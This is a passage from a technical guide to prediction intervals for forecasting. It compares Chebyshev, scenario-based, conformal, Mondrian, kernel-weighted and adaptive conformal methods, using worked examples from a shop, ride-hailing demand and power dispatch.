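| 90% | 1.645 | 2.11 | 3.16 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 2.98 | 4.47 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 6.67 | 10 |

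A 90% Chebyshev interval is therefore 1.9 times as wide as a normal one. If the errors are normal, the Chebyshev interval covers 99.8% of outcomes. At the steady shop, where demand is always between 90 and 110, it runs from about 82 to 118, so a decision based on it protects against demands that cannot occur.

The best evidence for Chebyshev intervals is Gardner's *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts* (1988). On 111 series from a forecasting competition, 90% Chebyshev intervals covered 90.8% of later observations, while 90% normal intervals covered only 72.9%. Chebyshev's bound is loose, so coverage this close to 90% is surprising. Gardner calculated the standard deviations from the data used in fitting, which made them too small for new data. He attributed the result mainly to the intervals' extra width, which made up for this. The extra width was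 not enough on series with fewer than 20 fitted observations, where the Chebyshev intervals covered 71.8%.

### Bounds that do not come from a target

Some conservative intervals are based on physical limits rather than a chosen coverage level. A solar farm's output must lie between zero and the capacity of its panels, and a hotel can't fill more rooms than it has. These intervals cover every outcome without requiring data or exchangeability, but they are often very wide, and quantities like demand may have no useful upper limit.

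The historical minimum and maximum describe only past demand. With 20 past demands, the range between them has 90.5% coverage (see the table of ranks), no more than the conformal interval. A planner who calls this range "the worst case" should expect demand to fall outside it about one day in ten.

The coverage of a fixed margin such as ±20% is unknown until someone measures it. With a forecast of 100, the interval runs from 80 to 120, which covers every day at the steady shop but only half the days at the erratic one, where demand ranges from 60 to 140. If the shop picks the margin before looking at the forecast errors, the share of held-out days inside it is an unbiased estimate of its coverage, with no correction needed. In the earlier example, 17 of the 19 calibration errors are 20 units or less, so the estimate would be 89% if the forecasts were all near 100. If the shop then adjusts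 the margin to reach a chosen share, the margin becomes an empirical quantile.

### Scenario-based bounds

The scenario approach, widely used in control engineering, treats each past case as a constraint that the solution must satisfy. The planner solves the resulting problem and then bounds the chance that the solution will violate a new case's constraint. For a convex problem with *d* decision variables and *m* independent past cases, this chance is at most d/(m + 1) on average.

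Choosing a margin is a one-variable problem. The smallest margin that covers all 20 of the shop's errors is the largest error, and a new error exceeds it with probability 1/21. The shop can also discard the *r* largest errors first, which raises the probability to (r + 1)/(m + 1). Discarding one of the 20 gives a probability of 2/21, so coverage is 90.5%, the same as for the conformal interval. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) proves that the conformal threshold is always the solution of a one-variable scenario problem with the largest errors discarded.

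The scenario approach is more distinctive with more variables. The shop could choose an order directly, without an interval, together with a limit that the order's cost would not have exceeded on any past day. With these two variables and 19 independent days, tomorrow's cost exceeds the limit with probability at most 2/20. Only the lowest and highest past demands determine this order, and the range between them also has coverage of 18/20.

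Interval predictor models, another example, fit a lower and an upper bound as functions of the inputs, making the band as narrow as possible while containing every past case. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) writes both these models and conformal prediction as scenario problems. Neither requires a particular data distribution, but each adjustable parameter in the band increases the number of cases needed for the same guarantee. To keep the average chance of a miss at 10% or below, a band with six parameters needs 59 past cases, whereas a single margin needs nine calibration errors, though the forecaster must first be fitted on other data.

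### Tightening bounds that always hold

A planner who has guaranteed bounds can combine them with a conformal interval. Outcomes never fall outside the bounds, so cutting off the parts of the interval that do loses no coverage. For example, a conformal interval of −2 to 6 for spare-parts demand can be cut to 0 to 6, because demand can't be negative. This works only for true limits, since cutting the interval at the highest demand on record would remove outcomes that can still occur.

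Li, Klamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Tightening Optimality Gap with Confidence Through Conformal Prediction*, go further and use the bounds as the starting point. They study economic dispatch, the problem of setting power stations' output to minimize total cost. Solving every case exactly can take too long, so they train neural networks to quickly produce a workable plan, whose cost can't be below the optimum, and a lower bound on the optimal cost. The optimal cost always lies between the plan's cost and the lower bound, but the gap may be too large for an operator to judge whether the plan is good enough.

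Their method uses training data to measure how far the true cost usually lies from each bound, moves the bounds inward accordingly, and calibrates the result with the conformal rank. The table gives average widths as a percentage of the optimal cost for three grids, each identified by its number of connection points.

| Grid | Guaranteed bounds | Tightened, 90% target | Tightened, 97.5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
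| 89 points | 0.410 | 0.187 | 0.239 |
| 118 points | 0.281 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| 1,354 points | 3.949 | 1.037 | 1.205 |

Observed coverage at the 90% target was between 89.7% and 90.3%. Giving up a tenth of the coverage cut the interval widths by 54% to 74%, and giving up only 2.5% cut them by 42% to 69%. The figures for the largest grid are less certain because they varied widely across the ten random data splits, and a poorly tuned network in one split inflated the errors.

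Much of the gain came from accepting less than full coverage rather than from the more elaborate method. Ordinary split conformal prediction around the better of the two bounds, with intervals cut off at the guaranteed limits, already reached 0.197, 0.105 and 1.308. The full method also chooses among several versions by comparing their widths on the calibration set, which lowers its formal coverage guarantee to roughly 88% at the sample sizes used.

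Moving every bound inward by the same amount removes a small part of a wide interval but most or all of a narrow one. In the experiments, before Li and colleagues corrected for this, coverage was only about 50% in the 5% of cases with the tightest original bounds, even though average coverage across all cases was on target. Their correction sets a minimum length, leaving shorter intervals unchanged and never shrinking longer ones below it. On the largest grid, this also reduced the average width from 1.306 to 1.037, because fewer of the permitted misses occurred in the easy cases.

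### When each alternative is the better choice

A ride-hailing company with steady demand and thousands of recent held-out errors can use plain quantiles of those errors. These quantiles give practically the same interval as conformal prediction, and most analysts already know how to compute them.

With very few errors, neither method can reach a 90% target. Five errors give coverage of at most 5/6, or 83%, so reaching 90% requires assumptions or information beyond those errors. The shop could assume normal errors and use a multiplier of about 2.3, or use a margin from similar products. Chebyshev's inequality is of limited help because its guarantee requires the true standard deviation, which is hard to estimate from five errors.

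Physical limits are the best choice when they are narrow enough to act on. A battery operator who knows that a charger will deliver between 6.8 and 7.2 kilowatts gains little from calibrating that range.

Very high stakes are also a reason to use physical limits. A conformal interval with 99.9% coverage requires at least 999 calibration errors, and a Chebyshev interval at that level multiplies the standard deviation by 31.6. A hospital planning its oxygen supply can instead multiply its number of beds by the highest flow a bed can draw. Supplying that much oxygen will be expensive, but the limit doesn't depend on past demand resembling the next emergency.

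When the underlying process changes, any interval built from old data becomes less reliable, including the historical range and the conformal interval. Wider intervals can still contain the outcomes after larger changes. In one of Gardner's series, the trend reversed just after the forecasts were made. All eight later observations stayed inside the 95% Chebyshev interval, while three stayed inside the normal interval.

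Old forecast errors can also leave an interval much too wide once the change is over. *Foundation or Formula* (2026) compares classical forecasting methods with TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecasting model from Google, on simulated series. After a sudden break in a series, the classical methods' 80% intervals covered 96.6% to 99.9% of outcomes, because the break had inflated their variance estimates. TimesFM-3's intervals covered 82.8% to 88.9% and were about half as wide. A shop whose customers have just changed could use a deliberately wide margin at first and return to calibrated intervals once it has enough forecast errors from the new period.

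## Choosing between global and local intervals

The split conformal interval built earlier has the same margin for every case. The shop adds and subtracts 23 units whether the day is a wet Tuesday in February or the last Saturday before Christmas. This is a global interval, because a single threshold computed from all cases pooled together sets its width. A local interval's width depends on the case's inputs, group, series or forecast horizon.

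The choice matters when errors are heteroskedastic, meaning that their spread differs from case to case. Suppose a ride-hailing company forecasts hourly trip requests in a district. Half the hours are quiet and half are busy. Errors are normally distributed within each group, with a standard deviation of 5 requests in quiet hours and 20 in busy ones. With ample calibration data and a 90% target, the two kinds of interval compare as follows.

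| Interval | Margin, quiet hours | Margin, busy hours | Average margin | Coverage, quiet hours | Coverage, busy hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | ±25.6 | ±25.6 | 25.6 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Local | ±8.2 | ±32.9 | 20.6 | 90% | 90% |

Both methods have marginal coverage of 90%, but the global interval covers nearly every quiet hour and only four busy hours in five. A company that relied on it would keep more drivers than it needs in quiet hours and run short too often on Friday evenings. The local intervals correct both problems and are 20% narrower on average, although they are wider in the busy hours.

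### Three distinctions behind the same two words

Researchers use "global" and "local" for three different things:

- **Width.** The margin can be constant, or it can change with the inputs.
- **Threshold.** A planner with many series can pool all their errors into one threshold, or compute a separate threshold for each series or group.
- **Coverage.** A guarantee can be marginal, averaging over all cases, or conditional, holding for cases with particular inputs.

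An interval can be local in one sense and global in another. If the company divides each error by the typical error for that hour and pools the results, the interval widths vary by hour, but all hours share one threshold and the guarantee is only marginal. If a chain gives each shop its own threshold, the widths differ between shops but not between days at the same shop.

### One threshold for all series or one for each

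*Foundation models for time series forecasting* (Achour, Bouher and colleagues, 2025) compares global and local conformal thresholds. The "global quantile" is computed from the calibration errors of all series together, while the "local quantile" uses only the errors of one series. Both use absolute errors, so the margin is constant within a series.

The study is mainly about pretrained forecasting models, which need no training on the user's data and so leave more of it for calibration. Its results also show how the number of errors affects the choice of threshold. The table gives average coverage against a 90% target for 1,428 monthly series of 66 observations each, forecast up to nine months ahead. LightGBM is a widely used program that fits decision trees, and Chronos is a pretrained model from Amazon. The error counts follow from how the study divided each series.

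| Forecaster | Errors per series | Separate thresholds | Pooled threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, 80% of data for training | About 8 | 83.3% | 89.9% |
| Ensemble of three statistical models | About 11 | 84.5% | 89.3% |
| LightGBM, 50% for training | 21 | 86.1% | 90.6% |
| Chronos | 25 | 89.3% | 91.0% |
| LightGBM, 20% for training | About 34 | 89.9% | 90.5% |

With only eight errors to calibrate on, even a threshold set at the largest covers the next error only eight times in nine if the errors are exchangeable. These series weren't exchangeable, which probably lowered coverage further. Pooling errors across series gives the same forecaster over 11,000 to calibrate on. The choice hardly mattered on 100 daily series with more than 600 errors each, where Chronos covered 91.0% of outcomes with separate thresholds and 90.6% with a pooled one.

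Separate thresholds can also make intervals needlessly wide. On 100 weekly series with about 15 errors each, the LightGBM intervals were 50% wider on average with separate thresholds than with a pooled one, although both covered over 99% of outcomes. With 15 errors, the conformal threshold is the largest error, so one unusual week sets the margin for a whole series.

The pooled results may look better than they are because they are averages over series. If the errors for a chain's biggest shop are ten times as large as those for its smallest, a pooled margin will be too narrow for the big shop and far too wide for the small one, but average coverage can still be 90%. Achour and colleagues do not report how coverage varied between series. A planner can reduce the problem by dividing each error by its series' typical error before pooling, then multiplying the pooled threshold by each series'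 typical error.

### Four ways to make the width local

**Errors divided by an estimated spread.** The planner fits a second model that predicts how large the error will be. Xie, Barber and Candès (2024), in *Boosted Conformal Prediction Intervals*, give the procedure:

1. On the training set, fit the forecaster μ(x) and a model σ(x) of the typical absolute error.
2. For each calibration case, compute the score |y − μ(x)| / σ(x).
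3. Take the score of rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold *q*.
4. For a new case, report μ(x) − qσ(x) to μ(x) + qσ(x).

In the ride-hailing example, the typical absolute errors are about 4 and 16, *q* is about 2.06, and the margins are 8.2 and 32.9. Only the ratio between the two spreads affects the intervals. If the second model doubled every estimate, *q* would halve and the intervals would stay the same. Like the calibration step, the second model should use errors on cases outside the forecaster's training data.

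**Conformalised quantile regression.** A planner can also predict the two bounds directly. Quantile regression fits a model to a chosen quantile by penalising errors on the two sides differently, much as the shop's 3-to-1 costs led it to the 75% quantile. For a 95% quantile, predicting too low costs 19 times as much as predicting too high. The resulting bounds adapt to the inputs but have no coverage guarantee in finite samples, which Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, supplied by adding a conformal step:

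1. On the training set, fit models lo(x) and hi(x) for the 5% and 95% quantiles.
2. For each calibration case, compute the score max(lo(x) − y, y − hi(x)). It is positive if the outcome fell outside the predicted bounds and negative if it fell inside.
3. Take the score of rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the correction *Q*.
4. For a new case, report lo(x) − Q to hi(x) + Q.

If the models predict 170 to 230 requests for Friday at 18:00 and 36 to 51 for Tuesday at 04:00, and *Q* is 3, the final intervals are 167 to 233 and 33 to 54. If the predicted bounds had been too wide, *Q* would be negative and both intervals would shrink. The bounds need not be symmetric around the forecast, which suits skewed demand. *Enhancing reliability in prediction intervals using point forecasters* (Sebastián, González-Guillén and Juan, 2024) describes this method as the standard conformal approach to regression.

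One weakness is that every case gets the same correction. Those 3 units on each side widen the Friday interval by 10% and the Tuesday one by 40%. A variant divides the score by hi(x) − lo(x), which makes the correction proportional to the width, but Xie and colleagues note that it did not produce narrower intervals in experiments. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, also found that the original typically gives narrower intervals than another competing version.

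**Mondrian conformal prediction** calibrates each group of cases separately. The planner divides the cases into groups without looking at the calibration outcomes, then runs the ordinary procedure inside each one. The rank argument applies within each group, so coverage is at least 1 − α for quiet hours and for busy hours separately, as Santos, Coscrato and colleagues (2026) state in *LoBoost*. Scaled errors and quantile regression don't guarantee coverage within each group.

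**Kernel-weighted calibration.** Fixed groups have hard edges, so an error at 16:59 may count fully towards a forecast for 16:00 and not at all towards one for 17:00. Kernel weighting lets every calibration error count, but gives more weight to similar cases. For a new input *x*, calibration case *i* gets the weight

wᵢ = K(xᵢ, x) / (K(x, x) + Σⱼ K(xⱼ, x)),

where the sum runs over the calibration cases and *K* might be exp(−d²/2h²), with *d* the distance between two inputs and *h* a bandwidth that the planner chooses. The threshold is the smallest error *t* for which the cases with errors up to *t* have a total weight of at least 1 − α.

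With a bandwidth of one hour and a forecast for 18:00, errors from 18:00 get a weight of 1, those from 17:00 and 19:00 get 0.61 each, and those from 16:00 and 20:00 get 0.14 each. The new case also has a weight of 1, which goes to an infinite error and plays the same role as the "+ 1" in the ordinary rank. At a 90% target, the interval is finite only if the raw weights of the calibration cases add up to at least nine, which they don't when the bandwidth is very small. A very large bandwidth reproduces the global interval.

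The simple weighted rule has no exact coverage guarantee, because the weights change with each new case. Leying Guan's localized conformal prediction, which Santos and colleagues cite as the source of this approach, adjusts the level to restore marginal coverage.

| Method | Does the width change with the inputs? | Threshold | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain split conformal | No | One | Marginal |
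| Scaled errors | Yes | One | Marginal |
| Conformalised quantile regression | Yes | One | Marginal |
| Mondrian | Only between groups | One per group | Within each group |
| Kernel-weighted, with Guan's adjustment | Yes | One per new case | Marginal |

### Recent variants and their gains

Xie and colleagues improve a standard score before calibration. They use gradient boosting, which adds many small corrections in sequence, to adjust μ(x) and σ(x), or the two quantile bounds, towards a goal such as even coverage or short intervals. The boosting uses only the training set, so the marginal guarantee still holds.

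An algorithm measured uneven coverage by searching for the groups of test cases whose coverage was furthest from the target. On data about medical spending, boosting cut the largest gap for scaled errors from 15.4 percentage points to 5.7. Conformalised quantile regression started at 5.5 points and did not improve with boosting, so a planner who already uses that method can expect little improvement from boosting on this measure.

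Gains in length were larger. On a blog dataset, boosting cut the average length of scaled-error intervals by 53%, and it shortened quantile-regression intervals by more than 10% on six of eleven datasets. But Xie and colleagues warn that the shortest intervals tend to cover too much where the spread is small and too little where it is large. In the ride-hailing example, the smallest average margin with 90% marginal coverage is 19.1, from margins of 10.8 in quiet hours and 27.5 in busy ones. Coverage is then 97% in quiet hours and 83% in busy ones. Narrowing an interval by a few units reduces coverage less in a busy hour than in a quiet one, so a procedure that minimizes only length will narrow the busy-hour intervals.

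LoBoost, the method of Santos and colleagues, forms its groups using the forecaster itself, which is made of boosted decision trees, so it needs no second model. Each tree sends a case to one of its end points, or leaves. Cases that reach the same leaves in the first few trees form a group. The method keeps dividing groups until they become too small, then merges the small ones.

Santos and colleagues compared LoBoost with a single global threshold on eleven datasets, using a score that adds the interval's width to a penalty of 2/α times the distance of any miss. Judging by their confidence intervals, LoBoost did better on seven datasets, worse on two and about the same on two. Its score was 23% lower on medical spending and 25% lower on wave-energy data, but less than 1% lower on two of the seven. More elaborate local methods often did better than LoBoost. On the largest dataset, scaling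 the errors gave a score of 5.7, compared with 9.6 for LoBoost, but took 253 seconds after the forecaster was ready, while LoBoost took 12.

Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, set an interval's width as a weighted sum of two kinds of uncertainty. One is noise in the outcome, which they estimate with quantile regression. The other comes from the model itself, especially where training data are sparse, and they estimate it from disagreement among many refitted models. They choose the ratio of the weights using held-out data. Across 17 datasets, the intervals were on average 28.2% and 17.4% narrower than those of two baselines that each used one component. These main experiments used the same held-out data to choose both the ratio and the threshold, so the exact conformal guarantee does not apply. A second version uses separate data for the two steps.

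Sebastián and colleagues consider a planner who receives several point forecasts and knows nothing about the models behind them. They predict each quantile as a linear function of the forecasts' average and standard deviation, on the reasoning that forecasters tend to disagree when a case is hard. They then correct the interval with width-adaptive conformal inference, which keeps a separate error rate αₜ[i] for each initial width *i* and updates it after every outcome:

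αₜ₊₁[i] = αₜ[i] + γ wₜ[i] (α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, γ sets how fast the error rates adjust, and the weight wₜ[i] is largest for widths near the one just used. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the error rate for that width by 0.045, which widens the next interval of similar initial width. A hit raises it by 0.005. If the method misses too often when it predicts narrow intervals, it can widen those and leave the wide ones almost unchanged. Sebastián and colleagues prove that, for a slightly different choice of weights, coverage within each band of widths approaches the target over time if the error rates stay within fixed limits. The combined method matched or beat the usual benchmarks for coverage and width on a synthetic example and on electricity prices.

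### Why no method can promise coverage for every input

Ideally, the coverage guarantee would hold for each exact set of inputs, such as a Friday at 18:00 with light rain and a temperature of 17.3 degrees. As mentioned earlier, no method can guarantee this for continuous inputs without further assumptions, a result that *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) credits to Vovk and colleagues. According to Azizi and colleagues, the interval would have to run from minus infinity to infinity.

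This is because a record of past cases contains almost no information about any one exact input. For any input *x* and any number *y*, however absurd, we can imagine a second world that matches the real one except in a tiny range of inputs around *x*, where demand always equals *y*. If only one case in a billion falls in that range, a record of 1,000 cases will almost never include one. Without such a case, the data and the resulting interval are the same in both worlds.

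A distribution-free guarantee has to hold in the second world too, so for every *y*, the interval at *x* must contain *y* about 90% of the time. The interval's expected length is the probability that it contains *y*, added up over all values of *y*. Since that probability is about 90% across the whole number line, the expected length is infinite.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* examines whether a weaker guarantee would help, such as 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. A crude way to get this is to run ordinary conformal prediction at a 99% target. If the intervals miss at most 1% of all cases, they can miss at most 10% of the cases in any such group. For the ride-hailing company, this raises the global margin from 25.6 to 46.5. The paper proves that no distribution-free method with the same guarantee can produce much narrower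 intervals than the crude one. Because the planner has not specified which groups matter, the method must protect all of them, including ones nobody would think to define.

Naming the groups in advance makes the problem manageable. Mondrian calibration handles groups that don't overlap, and *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) extends the guarantee to groups that do. A rainy Saturday, for example, belongs to both the weekend and the rainy days. Mondrian calibration would have to split the record into four cells to guarantee coverage for both groups. The paper's method instead makes the threshold a sum of terms, one for each group a case belongs to, and fits those terms to the conformity scores by quantile regression.

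Under further assumptions, coverage at each input can also approach the target as the sample grows, if quantile models converge on the true quantiles or groups shrink while still gaining calibration cases. A planner cannot tell from these results how close coverage is to the target with the data at hand.

### What a local interval costs

Dividing the calibration set leaves fewer errors for estimating each threshold. The table shows the effect for 1,000 independent calibration errors and a 90% target. The last column gives the standard deviation of the margin relative to its size, assuming that errors within each group are normal.

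| Grouping | Errors per group | Standard deviation of a group's coverage | Chance variation in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool | 1,000 | 0.9 points | 3% |
| Quiet and busy hours | 500 | 1.3 points | 4% |
| Hour of the day | About 41 | 4.5 points | 14% |
| Hour of the week | About 6 | No finite interval | No finite interval |

Separating quiet from busy hours is clearly worthwhile here because it removes coverage errors of 10 percentage points and adds less than half a point of noise. Separating all 24 hours is harder to justify unless their spreads differ a lot, since the company would be reacting partly to chance. Its margin for 18:00 could rise or fall by 14% after recalibration even if nothing about the city had changed.

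Intervals from small groups also tend to cover more than the target, because the conformal rank rounds up. At a 90% target, a group with 15 errors must use the largest one, which gives coverage of 15/16, or 94%. In tests by Santos and colleagues at the same target, the finest setting produced a median of 145 groups and 92.6% coverage. Raising the minimum group size to 200 reduced the number of groups to about three and coverage to 90.2%.

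Choosing groups from the calibration data also weakens the guarantee. LoBoost forms its groups using the calibration inputs, though not the outcomes, so the exact Mondrian guarantee doesn't directly apply. A bound with 95% confidence replaces it. When a group has 50 errors, this bound allows coverage at a given input to differ from the target by up to 23 percentage points, plus an allowance for differences within the group. With 1,000 errors, the 23 points fall to 4.5, and the allowance is still added.

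The second model can also be wrong, and marginal coverage can be correct even when it is. Suppose the ride-hailing company's spread model predicts twice as much spread in busy hours as in quiet hours, when the true ratio is four. Calibration then gives margins of about 13 in quiet hours and 26 in busy hours. Marginal coverage is 90%, and the average margin of 19.6 is lower than with the correct ratio. Yet coverage is 99% in quiet hours and 81% in busy ones, hardly better than with the global interval.

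A model built to predict something other than the spread of outcomes can miss that spread entirely. Santos and colleagues simulated data in which one input determined the average outcome and another determined the spread. The second input accounted for only 0.66% of the boosted trees' total improvement in fit, so LoBoost's groups were not based on it, and LoBoost improved only modestly on a global threshold. Methods that modelled the errors directly adapted much better, but they don't always help. Scaling brought no reliable benefit at the online grocer studied by Zhao and colleagues.

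A global interval is a reasonable choice when errors have a similar spread everywhere or when there is little past data. If the planner knows that the spread differs greatly between two groups, such as weekdays and weekends, a separate interval for each group may give most of the benefit of local intervals.

### Checking coverage by group, width and horizon

Marginal coverage on later data can't distinguish any of these cases, so the planner has to break the results down.

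The simplest check is to count how often outcomes fell inside the interval in each group that matters for the company's decisions, such as busy hours, weekends and bad weather. Each group's coverage needs a larger allowance for chance than the overall coverage does, because the group contains fewer test cases.

Software can search for badly covered groups, but the worst of many groups will look bad partly by chance. Santos and colleagues searched for the lowest coverage in any slice containing at least a fifth of the test cases. On their smallest dataset, with about 225 test cases, the slices they found averaged about 69% coverage for both LoBoost and the global threshold, although marginal coverage was 90%. To check how much of that gap, if any, is real, a planner can pick the slice on one half of the test data and measure its coverage on the other half.

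Coverage by predicted width shows whether the intervals are wide in the right places. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) sorts cases by estimated variance into three equal-sized bins and computes coverage and width in each. Sebastián and colleagues argue that coverage should not depend on width. The faulty spread model above would fail this check, with 99% coverage for its narrow intervals and 81% for its wide ones. Global intervals can't be tested this way because they all have the same width. A local method can pass even if its widths don't account for an input that matters, so the check by group is also needed.

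Finally, coverage can be broken down by forecast horizon. Errors usually grow further ahead, but Achour and colleagues, for example, use the same threshold for every step up to the horizon. Suppose a shop forecasts the next seven days, and its errors are normal with a variance proportional to the number of days ahead. A single margin that covers 90% of outcomes across the seven days then covers 99.9% of them one day ahead and about 79% seven days ahead. Giving each horizon its own threshold fixes this, but leaves only a seventh of the errors for setting each threshold. It still does not give a 90% chance that all seven days fall inside their intervals together.

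## Handling time order, several periods and many series

The coverage guarantee holds if the past forecast errors and tomorrow's error are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Forecast errors usually don't meet this condition, because their order in time matters.

### How time order breaks the guarantee

Suppose the shop's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10 units, and it has calibrated a 90% margin of 16.4 units from a long record. If sales start to climb and the forecasts lag 10 units behind, the same margin covers only 74% of days. If a competitor closes and the errors stay centred on zero but their standard deviation doubles, the margin covers 59%. Coverage also falls when the calibration set comes from one part of the year and the forecasts from another, as when a shop calibrates in autumn and orders for Christmas.

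Correlated errors are a subtler problem because misses can cluster even when coverage is right on average. A heatwave that the forecaster underestimates on Monday will probably continue on Tuesday. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.8 and their spread is constant, the margin still covers 90% of days in the long run. But the day after a miss, the chance of another miss is about 49%, compared with 10% for independent errors. A shop with enough spare stock for one bad day may not have enough for four in a row. Correlation also makes a short calibration set less reliable, since 19 consecutive errors may all come from one calm spell.

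These failures show up as runs of misses and as coverage that drifts over time. An annual average can hide both. For example, coverage of 95% for ten months and 65% for two averages 90%. Plotting coverage over a moving window makes them easier to see. With independent misses and a 90% target, coverage over 500 days has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, so 80% coverage over a window that long is very unlikely to be chance.

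Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, made this plot for forecasts of stock price volatility. Their non-adaptive intervals used the most recent 1,250 trading days, but coverage was at times far from 90% on some stocks. The intervals failed badly for the US mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès showed four of the twelve stocks they examined, chosen because the failure was clear, so the plots don't show how common it is.

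### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès proposed adjusting the error rate after every outcome. The planner keeps a working error rate α(t), uses it in place of α to set the day's interval, and then updates it:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss(t)).

Width-adaptive conformal inference, from the previous section, is a version of this rule with a separate rate for each initial width. In both, miss(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and the step size γ sets how fast the rate adjusts.

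The table shows five days at the shop with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02. The shop takes its margins from the 19 calibration errors used earlier, whose two largest values are 23 and 31. To keep the example short, we don't add the new errors to the set.

| Day | α(t) | Rank ⌈20(1 − α(t))⌉ | Margin | Actual error | miss(t) | α(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 18 | 23 | 26 | 1 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.082 | 19 | 31 | 12 | 0 | 0.084 |
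| 3 | 0.084 | 19 | 31 | 35 | 1 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 0.066 | 19 | 31 | 33 | 1 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 20 | Infinite | 14 | 0 | 0.050 |

A miss lowers the working rate by 0.018 and a hit raises it by 0.002, so nine hits cancel one miss. This ratio pulls the long-run share of misses towards 10%. By day 5 the shop needs the 20th smallest error but has only 19 errors, so the interval is infinite and useless for ordering stock.

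The infinite interval is also what makes the guarantee work. Once α(t) drops below zero, the interval contains everything, so the next outcome must be a hit and α(t) rises again. Above one, the interval is empty and the reverse happens. The working rate therefore never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over *T* days gives

α(T+1) − α(1) = γ × (αT − number of misses),

and because the left side is bounded, the share of misses can differ from α by at most (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/(γT). The argument uses no assumption about the data at all. It does fail if the planner replaces infinite intervals with a finite cap that demand can exceed.

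The bound shrinks slowly. With a starting rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, it is 181/T. After a year of daily forecasts, it allows a deviation of 50 percentage points, which is too large for the bound to be useful. After a year of hourly forecasts, it allows about 2 points. A step size of 0.05 reduces the daily figure to about 5 points but makes the intervals fluctuate more. Coverage can be much closer to the target than the bound guarantees, as local coverage was on all twelve stocks.

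The guarantee for adaptive conformal inference applies to long-run average coverage, not to coverage on any one day. A planner could achieve exactly 90% coverage in the long run without looking at any data by reporting an infinite interval on nine days out of every ten and an empty one on the tenth. Adaptive conformal inference does not normally behave like this, but its guarantee allows misses to cluster on the busiest days.

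Holding the long-run share of misses too close to the target can also make each day's coverage less accurate. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, study methods whose share of misses must stay within a multiple of T^(−β) of α on every data sequence. They examine how far each day's coverage, given the past, strays from 90% when the data are independent draws from one distribution. A method can meet the requirement without making these deviations add up at a faster rate if β is at most 1/2, but not if β is larger.

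Even perfect 90% intervals produce a varying number of misses. Over 1,000 independent days, the count averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 9.5. Forcing it much closer to 100 means widening or narrowing intervals that were already right. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step has β = 1, the tightest case, so its coverage keeps fluctuating even when nothing is changing. Gui and colleagues instead use the ordinary split conformal interval and override it only when the miss count is about to leave the permitted range.

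### Choosing how fast to react

With a large step size, the intervals adapt quickly but are erratic, and with a small one they barely adapt. In their 2022 sequel, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès run several step sizes at once and give more weight to those that have done well recently. Their method, DtACI, has a bound on coverage over short periods as well as long ones, and the planner doesn't need to know the size of the shift in advance.

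Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bellman Conformal Inference*, plan three periods ahead, balancing the length of upcoming intervals against the risk of misses. In their tests, adaptive conformal inference gave a moderate fraction of infinite intervals with a step size of 0.1 but none with 0.008, while their method gave none with either. Their method's intervals were much shorter than those from adaptive conformal inference when the forecaster's own intervals were badly calibrated. On stock volatility, where the forecaster's intervals were already nearly calibrated, adaptive conformal inference gave the shortest intervals.

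### Rolling errors and conformal PID control

The simplest way to follow a changing process is to calibrate on recent errors only. Suppose the shop keeps the latest 100 daily errors, and the spread of new errors doubles. Coverage drops immediately from 90% to 59%, recovers to about 81% after 50 days, when half the errors in the window are new, and returns to 90% after 100 days. A shorter window recovers faster but gives a noisier margin.

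Two methods by Xu and Xie refine the rolling window. EnbPI (2021) fits many models to resampled data and computes the error for each past observation using only the models that were not trained on it, much as the jackknife+ does. As outcomes arrive, it replaces the oldest errors with new ones without refitting the models. SPCI (2023) drops the assumption that every error in the window is equally informative. It predicts the quantiles of the next error from the latest errors, so a run of large errors leads to a wider interval. The guarantees for both methods depend on assumptions about the error process and on the accuracy of the estimates (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*).

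Conformal PID control adjusts the margin itself rather than the error rate. The name comes from the proportional–integral–derivative controllers that engineers use in thermostats and cruise control. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) sets the next margin as

q(t+1) = g(t) + η(miss(t) − α) + r(sum of all past values of miss − α).

The middle term is the proportional part. In the basic version, g(t) is today's margin, so with η = 10 units a miss adds 9 units to the margin and a hit subtracts 1. The last term, the integral part, responds to the accumulated surplus or shortage of misses, gently at first and then steeply, which corrects persistent errors. For the derivative part, the planner replaces g(t) with a forecast of the next error's size. This can widen the intervals before a predictable period of larger errors, such as December, instead of after the first misses.

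A sensible η depends on the units of demand. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to set η to a fixed fraction of the range between the largest and smallest recent errors.

### How the newer methods compare

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 keep this feedback and change other parts of the procedure. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises past errors so that the calibration set reflects a distribution shift sooner. It keeps the long-run guarantee because it does not change the update of α(t).

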